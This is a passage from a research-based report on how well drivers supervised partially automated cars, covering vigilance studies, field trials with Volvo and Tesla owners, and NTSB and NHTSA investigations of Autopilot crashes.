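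IIHS rated cars from model years 2021 to 2024, so the results apply only indirectly to cars built by 2020. The Tesla software it rated also predated the changes in the 2023 recall. IIHS expected rapid improvement, but in January 2026 its list still contained only the original 14 systems, and it announced no new safeguard ratings between mid-May and late October that year.

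## Did drivers supervise less?

People's attention fades when they spend a long time watching for something that seldom happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*, NASA researchers saw this in highly automated cockpits, where pilots found a system harder to monitor the better it worked.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines can make this worse. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and deal with whatever it can't do. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) apply her idea to Level 2 drivers, who must stay attentive to technology they can't fully control.

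If a car needs its driver's help once every ten minutes, a driver who looks away will soon get a fright and learn to watch. If a better system needs help only once every ten hours, the same driver can look away for days without seeing anything go wrong. Suppose the driver looks away 10% of the time with the worse system and 30% with the better one. In 100 hours, the worse system needs help 600 times, and the driver is looking away for about 60 of them. The better system needs help ten times, and the driver is looking away for about three. Less supervision therefore doesn't have to mean more crashes, but the driver misses a larger share of the emergencies.

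Researchers describe a driver who has stopped following what the car and the traffic are doing as "out of the loop". According to *Were they in the loop during automated driving* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2016), such drivers may struggle to take back control because they are tired from having too little to do or have turned to some other activity.

### A month with a borrowed Volvo

IIHS and MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for four weeks. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and the other ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring. The researchers recorded how often drivers took both hands off the wheel, used a phone or adjusted the car's controls.

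In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported that the longer the ten Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to let go of the wheel or handle a phone. By the end of the month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to eDriving, a trade website. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more distracted than when driving manually.

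Ten drivers is a small sample, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 29 in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared three groups who drove the same two Volvos between 2016 and 2019. Group A's data overlapped with the 2021 study's. Groups B and C drove after software updates that kept the automatic steering on with fewer interruptions, and group C's cars also had more urgent reminders to hold the wheel.

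Analysts coded 138.8 hours of motorway driving, second by second. The table shows the share of that time drivers spent on activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, operating the centre screen, eating or grooming.

| Group | Weeks | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, with Pilot Assist | Hours recorded with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
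| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but they later became less careful. That fits the idea that people relax once they trust a system, but the last column is a reason for caution. Group B's 24.7% comes from 0.6 hours of driving, so it amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. Almost all of that was eating, grooming and similar activities, and a couple of long meals could account for most of it.

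Group C provides better evidence because its drivers used Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours. From the start, they were distracted about a third of the time with it on, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. The difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks. In the next two, it was small enough to be due to chance, partly because these drivers had also become more distracted when driving manually.

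It is unclear exactly why group C behaved differently. Its members drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups, and their training had emphasised the benefits of the systems, while the other groups had heard more about the limits. The trial supports the claim that drivers did more of other things with Pilot Assist on, but the finding that they got steadily worse over the month is based on very little driving.

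Drivers in group A took both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, up from 0.5%, but those in group B hardly ever let go. The good result for adaptive cruise control alone didn't hold for group B, whose odds of distraction in the second fortnight were twice as high with it as in manual driving.

Some research points the other way. McDonnell and colleagues (2023), whose work Reagan and colleagues discuss, measured drivers' workload through brain activity. Drivers new to partial automation had about the same workload with or without it. After six weeks of practice, their workload was higher with the system on than off, which is hard to reconcile with drivers relaxing and reaching for their phones. However, workload with the system on fell over the six weeks on a simple motorway, so drivers may relax mainly where there is little to do.

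### Owners who were used to Autopilot

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) recorded 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing motorway traffic, rather than people still learning about a car they had borrowed for a month. When the owners switched on Autopilot, glances downwards and towards the centre of the dashboard immediately rose above 18%, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. Both stayed high until the driver was about to switch the system off.

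Owners also looked away from the road for longer. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot. Just before switching it off, drivers looked down or at the centre of the dashboard more than anywhere else off the road, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road in between.

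The camera recorded where people looked but not why. Engadget's *Tesla drivers become 'inattentive' when using Autopilot, study finds* pointed out that the researchers presumed downward and central glances had nothing to do with driving. Some drivers may have been checking the map, though they still couldn't have seen brake lights ahead while looking at it.

Another study, *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, compared the glances of 16 Tesla owners using Autopilot with those of people tuning a radio while driving manually. The two patterns were somewhat similar, although the Autopilot users varied much more. But tuning a radio takes a few moments, whereas Autopilot may be on for an hour. The owners' glances were also unrelated to whether they held the wheel, so measuring only steering force is a poor way to check whether drivers are watching the road.

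A 2019 study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and Virginia Tech used recordings of people driving cars with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping systems. Some drivers owned their cars and others had borrowed them. Owners were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with both systems on as with them off, while borrowers tended to be more attentive with the systems on. The borrowers' recordings came from NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, for which 120 drivers each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks.

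This suggests that people change how they use these systems over months of experience, and that experienced users then behave differently within seconds of switching one on. But owners and borrowers differ in other ways. Owners may like the features more, and may be less self-conscious than volunteers in a research vehicle. Separating the effect of experience from these differences would require a study that followed the same people from their first day with a system to their second year.

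### Learning how long the car would wait

Drivers also learned how the reminders worked. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car checked for force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it flashed a message, then added beeps, and eventually slowed down and blocked Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

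The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. The table gives the estimated number of reminders per 1,000 miles.

| Week | Ended at the silent message | Went on to sounds or a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

By the fourth week, the car was displaying a silent reminder to put a hand on the wheel about every three miles, and drivers were responding before it made a noise. Around these reminders, their hands were off the wheel for 33 percentage points more of the time than in the first week. They also looked away more, did more things unrelated to driving, and took their hands off again about a second sooner after the message disappeared.

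The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road without unpleasant consequences. The reminders partly succeeded, because long lapses became rarer. But nudging the wheel didn't prove that a driver was watching the traffic, and in 3% of cases drivers nudged it with a knee or another part of the body.

Drivers had to look away from the road to read silent reminders on the display. They spent 77% of the time looking at the road just before a reminder appeared, and 56% while it was showing. In about half of these cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

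Four of the 14 drivers ignored the car's reminders long enough for it to lock them out, 16 times in all. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so the average driver's behavior is a poor guide to the worst driver's. The study made no comparison with manual driving. It also covered only the seconds around each reminder, so it can't show how much of a whole trip the drivers spent looking away.

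### The evidence that Autopilot drivers stayed vigilant

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a much more favourable conclusion in 2019. According to the abstract of *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, drivers in their sample used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles and maintained "functional vigilance". The researchers examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot switched off, identified more than 8,600 "tricky situations" among them, and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time.

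According to a summary by Rei in *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and responded promptly in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and the researchers found no slow responses or missed hazards.

This is much more driving than in the Volvo trial. The total was 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot. Fridman and colleagues also measured something closer to what matters for safety, since a driver can glance at a phone on an empty road and still look up in time for roadworks. If the drivers had been paying almost no attention, they should have reacted too late in some of those thousands of situations.

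The researchers studied only cases that began with Autopilot switching off, which is a weakness. They would have missed a driver who was looking at a phone while Autopilot braked for the car ahead. Morando and colleagues found that owners stopped looking away as the switch-off approached, so Fridman's cases may come from the moments when drivers were most attentive.

The drivers missed no hazards in about 8,700 tricky situations, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,900, by the same calculation that applies to false braking. At the rate these drivers met such situations, that would be one missed hazard every 37,500 miles, or one every few years for a typical driver. The concern in vigilance research is also that people miss hazards that almost never occur, and a sample of common problems contains few of those.

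The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* went further and argued that the study avoided the hardest questions about how people and automation interact. That seems too harsh. Fridman and colleagues provide good evidence that experienced users handled routine difficulties well, but their method couldn't show how those users would cope with a rare failure without warning.

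### Looking at the road and still not acting

Victor and colleagues (2018), from Volvo and elsewhere, tested that kind of failure on a track. In three experiments, 106 people supervised a highly reliable car. For about half an hour nothing went wrong. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation didn't respond.

Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explicitly told them about the system's limits and their own responsibility. These drivers evidently expected the car to deal with the object, and by the time they understood that it wouldn't, it was too late to act.

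A test track can exaggerate this. Volunteers know that researchers are unlikely to let them get hurt, and some may have wanted to see what the car would do. Even so, time spent looking away is an incomplete measure of supervision, because a camera would have recorded these drivers as attentive until they crashed.

More obvious inattention can also keep drivers from responding. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (2023) in which people using partial automation turned to other tasks and then did not recover from a sudden failure, although they had been told to watch for one.

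Drivers who notice that the system has stopped may still need time to work out what has happened. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied what drivers did when hands-free automation switched itself off on real roads. Their glances at the road became shorter, and they looked repeatedly back and forth between the road and the instrument panel. The researchers suggest that the drivers were trying to find out why the system had stopped or whether it was still on. A clearer display could shorten that search, which happens when drivers need to give the road their full attention.

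### What drivers thought the systems could do

If people crash because they expect the car to act, the system's name may be one source of that expectation. In 2019 IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without telling them which carmaker sold each one. Nearly half (48%) thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". The figure was 33% or less for each of the other names, including ProPILOT Assist and Super Cruise, even though Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that allowed hands-free driving.

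Names can clearly suggest abilities that a system lacks. It is less certain how much of the gap comes from the word itself, because Autopilot was already famous and many people would have recognised it as Tesla's. Most of those surveyed also didn't own such a car, so they didn't have the manual, warnings and daily experience that an owner has.

Owners weren't always better informed, however. In 2022 IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. Of the Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. The difference between Super Cruise and Autopilot, which the names don't explain, may come from Super Cruise's hands-free design or from the kind of person who buys a Cadillac.

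Mueller and colleagues report that regular users in the IIHS research also believed activities such as using a phone were safer with the system on than in manual driving. These users found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more, and many misunderstood what a lockout was. Someone who holds these beliefs has a reason to do other things at the wheel and to answer reminders just in time to avoid a lockout.

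Some users of Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving deliberately got round the check for hands on the wheel, according to Mukherjee and colleagues' summary of 103 interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023). Others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits. Better information could help these users, but it would do little to stop people from deliberately evading the check.

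### Takeovers in ordinary traffic

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 twenty-second clips of 364 drivers taking back control from the car outside an experiment. About two-thirds of the clips involved the carmaker's own system, and the rest involved openpilot, software from the company comma.ai.

Many takeovers are planned, for example when a driver wants to turn or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these and kept 6,206 cases in which the car was following its lane or another vehicle. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the typical gap was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake often switches the system off.

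The time to collision is more informative. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

The driver may be doing nothing wrong in these cases. Suppose a car is 25 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. It will start to rise only if the driver brakes hard enough:

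braking needed = closing speed² / gap

If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, a driver closing on it at 5 m/s from 25 m away must brake harder than 5²/25, or 1 m/s², to increase the time to collision from its initial 5 seconds. Braking at 0.5 m/s² reduces the closing speed, but after one second the time to collision has still dropped to 4.5 seconds. At 2 m/s² it would have risen to 7 seconds. The danger can therefore keep growing briefly after the driver takes over, especially if the braking builds up gradually.

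Wang and Zhou also used drivers' braking after takeovers to estimate how a person would have approached the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster, relative to the gap, than this estimate predicted. That is a sign of supervision, since the drivers must have noticed the car's approach and judged it too fast. But the measure improved predictions of takeovers only slightly. The published clips also show the road and not the driver's face, so a viewer can't tell whether someone who braked late had been looking at a phone or had been watching and waiting for the car to brake.

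Waiting could be a serious mistake. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the most dangerous cases. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of these, the vehicle was plainly visible in the video, but the car's recorded signals missed it, showed it late, or didn't match it.

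## What did crash investigators find?

In the dangerous cases that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the driver took over. Crash investigators study cases where neither the driver nor the car acted in time. Two US agencies have investigated such crashes in cars with partial automation. The NTSB examined a few in detail, and NHTSA reviewed hundreds. Both concentrated on Tesla's Autopilot, so their findings apply to other makers' systems only where the designs are similar.

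The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of an accident and may also list contributing factors. It doesn't decide who is legally at fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a 2015 Tesla Model S across northern Florida from one job to the next. Near Williston, an oncoming lorry turned left across his side of the road. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed him. The car ran on for another 277 metres, through two fences and into a utility pole. The lorry driver was unhurt.

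For the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), investigators reconstructed the trip from data the car had stored.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:55 pm | The trip begins |
| About 4:30 | The car almost stops, and the driver takes control and then switches Autosteer back on |
| 4:34:21 | He raises the set speed to 74 mph, where the limit is 65 mph; this is his last input |
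| 4:34:38 | From here on, speed control detects no vehicle ahead |
| 4:36:02 | The car comes over a low crest, 345 metres from the junction |
| 4:36:13 | The car hits the trailer |

Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During those 37 minutes, the car detected force on the steering wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1%. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel and sounded a chime after six of them, but never reached the second, louder chime. The driver evidently did just enough to keep the system on. The longest stretch without detected force or an alert lasted nearly six minutes, or about 7 miles at the 70 mph he had set for much of the trip.

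The driver may have held the wheel for longer than the 25 seconds the car recorded. In 2017 the NTSB believed the car would detect the weight of a driver's hands on the wheel, but in a later report it accepted that resting hands might not register. Even so, the car recorded no action by him in the 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

The car did not react to the lorry either, and gave the driver no warning. Its collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) were switched on, but its records contained no sign that it had identified the lorry as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Like others of the time, these systems were not designed to detect crossing traffic, so the driver had to notice the lorry himself.

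The driver had time to brake. At 74 mph, the 345 metres from the crest took 10.4 seconds, and a car braking at 8 m/s² needs only 68 metres to stop from that speed. The 10.4 seconds slightly overstates the time he had to react, because a witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the lorry began to turn, and a lorry in a turning lane is not yet an emergency. But he didn't have to stop completely. The car struck the 22-metre lorry about 14 metres behind its front bumper. If the lorry was moving at 15 mph (an assumption, since its speed is unknown), its tail would have cleared the car's path in less than 1.5 seconds. Braking at a little over 2 m/s², starting five seconds before impact, would have let it pass.

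The NTSB never learned what the driver was doing instead, partly because his phone and one of his laptops were damaged. It found no sign of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and his phone records showed no call or text near the time of the crash.

The board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design had contributed, because it allowed the car driver to stop supervising for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla warned against. Police cited the lorry driver for failing to yield. A blood test showed that he had used marijuana, but investigators couldn't tell whether it had impaired him. They thought guards on the side of the trailer were unlikely to have saved the Tesla driver, because such guards are usually tested at only 35 mph.

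Not everyone accepted that the design was partly to blame. The driver's family said it was "simply not the case" that the car had killed him, according to Fortune's *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017). NHTSA had closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, since the systems had performed as designed. The two agencies didn't disagree about the facts. Both asked whether the equipment had worked as its makers intended, but the NTSB also asked whether that was good enough for the people who would use it.

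Board member Christopher Hart expanded on this point in a separate statement. Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads", and Hart noted that the road at Williston was arguably a highway. He also thought very few owners read the manual, and that some who did would experiment to find out how much the car could do.

### Culver City, 2018

On 22 January 2018, a Tesla hit a fire engine on a motorway in Culver City, California. Firefighters had stopped the engine diagonally across the carpool lane, with its emergency lights flashing, to deal with an earlier collision. When the vehicle ahead changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated and struck the engine at 31 mph (50 km/h). It gave a warning only about 7 metres before impact. The fire engine was empty, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

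This crash lacked two of the complications at Williston. Autopilot was on the type of road Tesla had intended it for, so a map that restricted it to motorways would not have prevented the crash, and no other driver had caused the emergency. The probable cause summarised in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) includes both the driver's inattention and the Autopilot design that permitted it. At Williston, the board had listed the design only as a contributing factor.

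### Mountain View, 2018

Two months later, on 23 March, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving his 2017 Tesla Model X to work through Mountain View, California. Autopilot steered the car into the long triangle of empty road between the motorway and an exit lane that splits off to the left. Painted lines mark the sides of the triangle, which widens until it ends at a concrete barrier.

| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier's crash cushion | What the car did |
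|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | More than 171 m | Followed another car at about 65 mph, 25 metres behind it |
| 5.9 s | 171 m | Steered left, towards the triangle |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | No longer detected a vehicle ahead, and began to speed up from 62 mph |
| 0 s | 0 m | Struck the cushion at 71 mph |

The acceleration was normal for adaptive cruise control. The driver had set a speed of 75 mph, but the Tesla had been following a slower car. When the Tesla left that car's lane, the cruise control had no car to follow, so the Tesla sped up towards the set speed. It hit the barrier with about 31% more energy than if it had stayed at 62 mph. It gave no collision warning and didn't brake, because Tesla had designed those functions to recognise vehicles, not the end of a barrier.

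The driver didn't brake or steer. Traffic cones and a fallen plastic barricade were in front of the barrier, and no vehicle blocked his view of them. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 62 mph stops in 48 metres, so if he had looked up when the car was 114 metres away, he would have had more than two seconds to react and still stop.

Investigators could not establish exactly why Autopilot steered left. The line on the right of the triangle was faded and the one on its left was clearer. Tesla's engineers thought the software had briefly lost track of the lane or had followed the clearer line. The NTSB attributed the error to the limits of the software that processed the camera images. The spot was also hard for human drivers. Other vehicles had damaged the crash cushion there at least 12 times since 2006.

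The driver already knew about the problem. His family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered towards the triangle on many occasions. The car's data showed two similar events on his morning drives, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds. On 19 March he also messaged the friend about nearly hitting the barrier again. He did not correct the steering before the crash four days later.

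The probable reason was that he was distracted by a game on his phone. Logs showed that the game was in the foreground when the car crashed, and that he had played it at about the same time every morning that week. The phone was also using roughly as much data as an online game needs. This is strong evidence that the game was running, but weaker evidence of where he was looking in the last six seconds, because the logs couldn't show whether he was holding the phone. The NTSB therefore called distraction by the game "likely".

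By the car's measure, he was a fairly attentive driver. It detected force on the wheel for about two-thirds of the time Autopilot was on, compared with 1% in the Williston crash. In the final 19 minutes it gave him two visual alerts, only one of which was followed by a sound. When following another vehicle on that kind of road, the car waited three minutes after last detecting the driver's hands before it gave a first alert. It last detected his hands about six seconds before the crash, so it was not close to alerting him again.

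Other organisations had a part in his death. The barrier's crash cushion was designed to collapse and slow a car, but a Toyota had crushed it 11 days earlier. The Toyota's driver survived, despite hitting it at more than 75 mph. The highway patrol failed to report the damage. Workers from the state's road department discovered it, but the department had set no date to replace the cushion. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have lived if the cushion had been working. It also criticised his employer, Apple, for having no policy against using a phone while driving.

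Tesla had also tried to send the car new software that improved how it processed camera images, but all 13 attempts in the nine days before the crash failed because of a poor connection. Whether the newer version would have kept the car in its lane is unknown.

### Delray Beach, 2019

On 1 March 2019, almost three years after Williston, a 2018 Tesla Model 3 drove under a lorry's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The lorry was crossing the car's lanes from a farm's private road. It had slowed for a stop sign but hadn't stopped, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The trailer again tore off the car's roof, and its driver died.

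Tesla had changed its cameras and recognition software since Williston, but drivers could still switch on Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic, and the outcome was the same. The NTSB listed much the same causes as before, but added as contributing factors Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that carmakers had such restrictions. The board had recommended both the restrictions and the checks after Williston.

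The table sets out how the NTSB divided responsibility in each case.

| Crash | The car's driver | Autopilot's design | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Cause: inattention due to overreliance | Contributed: allowed long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance | Cause: lorry driver failed to give way |
| Culver City | Cause: inattention, overreliance and use against Tesla's guidance | Cause: allowed disengagement | None |
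| Mountain View | Cause: distraction, likely by a phone game, and overreliance | Cause: steered out of the lane. Contributed: ineffective monitoring | Made the injuries worse: highway patrol and road department left the cushion unrepaired |
| Delray Beach | Cause: inattention due to overreliance | Contributed: allowed disengagement; Tesla didn't limit where the system worked | Cause: lorry driver failed to give way. Contributed: NHTSA had no method of checking carmakers' limits |

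Investigators cited "overreliance" in all four cases, but they had to infer it because nobody could observe what the drivers believed about their cars. At Williston, the board inferred it from a long record of hands-off driving on unsuitable roads, which is reasonable support. The term fits the Mountain View driver less well, because he knew that Autopilot made mistakes at the place where he crashed. He may have relied on it too much, or he may have lost track of where he was while playing a game.

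### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

Four investigations can't show whether these failures were typical, but NHTSA had much more material. In 2021 it opened an investigation, PE21-020, after Teslas using Autopilot had struck vehicles at emergency scenes, and in June 2022 it widened the investigation as EA22-002. It closed the case on 25 April 2024, after Tesla had recalled the cars. By then the investigation covered about two million Teslas from the 2012 to 2023 model years, many of them built after 2020. But NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports the same patterns across all Tesla models and hardware versions, so they aren't limited to the newer cars.

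The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, analysts studied video from the cars' cameras and other recorded data. For the other 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions and had video and data for only some. They set aside 489 crashes for reasons such as missing information, another vehicle being at fault, or Autopilot being off. The remaining 467 fell into three groups, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

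| Type of crash | 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally switched off the steering | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 | 16 |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

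The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA looked at 29 fatal crashes in total but put the other 16 in categories it excluded from its findings, so accounts of the review can differ widely depending on which crashes they count. NHTSA gives 49 injuries for all 211 frontal crashes, but its table records all 49 in the 143 earlier crashes and has no injury figures for the later ones.

The review included only crashes, so it is good evidence of how supervision fails but almost no evidence of how often. If drivers using Autopilot noticed 980 of 1,000 stopped vehicles in time, the 20 crashes would mostly involve drivers who braked late or not at all. If they noticed 999, the one crash would probably look the same. The review also had no comparison group of crashes in manual driving, where people also fail to notice things. And NHTSA set aside 165 crashes in which another vehicle was at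 fault, so in the crashes that remained, the Tesla's driver was more likely to have missed something.

### How long drivers could have seen the hazard

For 109 of the frontal crashes, analysts had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 300 m or more |
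| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 150 to 300 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 60 to 150 m |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Under 60 m |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. Even at 30 m/s, when a driver has to start braking hard 1.9 seconds before reaching the hazard, that would have left at least three seconds to notice it and react. In the 42 crashes where the hazard was visible for between two and five seconds, some attentive drivers would have stopped in time and others would have hit the object more slowly. A collision was close to unavoidable at that speed only in the remaining eight. The people who made these judgements had hindsight and knew where to look in the video, so they probably overestimated slightly how well an attentive driver would have done.

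The data for 135 crashes also showed what the driver did. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. Braking in the last second doesn't achieve much. A driver travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who begins full braking when one second away from a stopped vehicle still hits it at about 20 m/s (74 km/h).

Two of NHTSA's examples involve cars built after 2020. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y hit the side of a turning lorry in Warrenton, Virginia, and someone died. The same kind of crash had happened at Williston seven years earlier. In March 2023, a 2022 Model Y in North Carolina hit and seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it, and could have avoided the child or at least hit the child less hard.

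### Drivers who had passed the car's check

NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while not watching the road, even though they had met the requirements of Tesla's driver-engagement check.

In the crashes at emergency scenes, NHTSA found that drivers could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact, and that the cars had given few alerts. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 240 metres in 8 seconds. Allowing for the distance needed to stop, a driver at that speed would have had about six seconds to notice the flashing lights and decide what to do.

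The check was too slow to help. The Mountain View car allowed three minutes before its first alert, and a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 5.4 km in that time. A driver could nudge the wheel, look down at a phone, approach a fire engine and hit it before any alert was due. Even the 15 seconds that Europe's Regulation 79 allows would have been too long, because the whole approach took only 8 seconds. A low number of alerts before a crash therefore doesn't show that the driver had been supervising.

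A camera that reacted within three or four seconds of the driver looking away might have caught some of these drivers, but not drivers like those in the Volvo track experiments, who crashed while looking at the object.

### Crashes after the steering switched off

In 111 crashes, the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident. The car then drifted out of its lane, and usually off the road, with the speed control still on. Among the 55 cases that analysts studied in detail, 43 cars crashed less than five seconds after the driver cancelled Autosteer.

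NHTSA blamed both disengaged drivers and the system's design. Neither would have been enough alone, because a driver watching the road would have seen the car drift, and the car would not have drifted if the automatic steering had resumed by itself after the nudge.

In the 145 crashes involving a loss of grip, a driver who was watching the road would often still have reacted too late, because the car left its lane almost immediately after it began to slide. A bend with a radius of 250 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 3.6 m/s² at 30 m/s. If a wet road can provide only 4 m/s², the tyres have almost no grip left for a correction. The driver's best chance to prevent the crash came earlier, when deciding whether to use Autopilot in the rain at that speed. Tesla recommended against using it in such conditions but left the decision to the driver.

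Loss of grip accounted for 43% of the 216 later crashes in the three groups, up from 21% of the 251 earlier ones, while the share of frontal crashes fell from 57% to 31%. These changes may reflect which crashes reached NHTSA more than any improvement in how well the cars detected obstacles, because the two sets of crashes came from different material and the analysts knew much less about the later set.

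### How Tesla compared with other carmakers

NHTSA also requested information from other makers of Level 2 systems and tried out their cars. It compared how much control each system took, where it worked, how it responded to hazards, how it kept the driver engaged, how easily the driver could switch it on, and what the maker called it. It concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier". Autopilot did a lot of the driving and was available in many places, but its check on the driver was weak. That weakness mattered more because a capable system gives its driver fewer reasons to watch the road.

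When the driver steered, Autosteer turned off and stayed off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane centring and then resumed it automatically. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", because other makers generally used words such as "assist" that suggest the driver still has a role.

The published comparison includes no scores or names of rival systems, so outsiders can't check how much Tesla differed from the next maker. In independent tests in 2020, Euro NCAP found the same mismatch in the Model 3. IIHS's later ratings suggest that weak checks were common among other makers too, but Autopilot did more than other systems while the driver wasn't watching.

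These findings don't rank the makers by how often their cars crashed. Teslas sent much, but not all, of their crash data automatically, while most of the other companies that NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly from customers who filed claims. The agency therefore judged the systems by how they worked and by what had happened in the crashes it could examine, rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash rates.

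## Why did no car of the period dispense with supervision?

By the end of 2020, no carmaker had sold a car whose driver was allowed to stop watching the road. Audi came closest, with a Level 3 system for traffic jams that it built into a car but never switched on for customers. Tesla sold cars on the promise that later software would let them drive themselves, but their drivers still had to supervise in late 2026. Both companies faced the same difficulty. If the driver might be reading, the car has to deal with every hazard itself.

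### What Level 3 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) contains the most detailed list of requirements. The UN adopted the first version in June 2020, too late for the cars of the period. The regulation covers systems that drive a car within one lane of a motorway, at up to 60 km/h in the first version.

The system must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and for some situations the regulation gives exact limits. If a slower vehicle cuts in, for example, the system must avoid hitting it when

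time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

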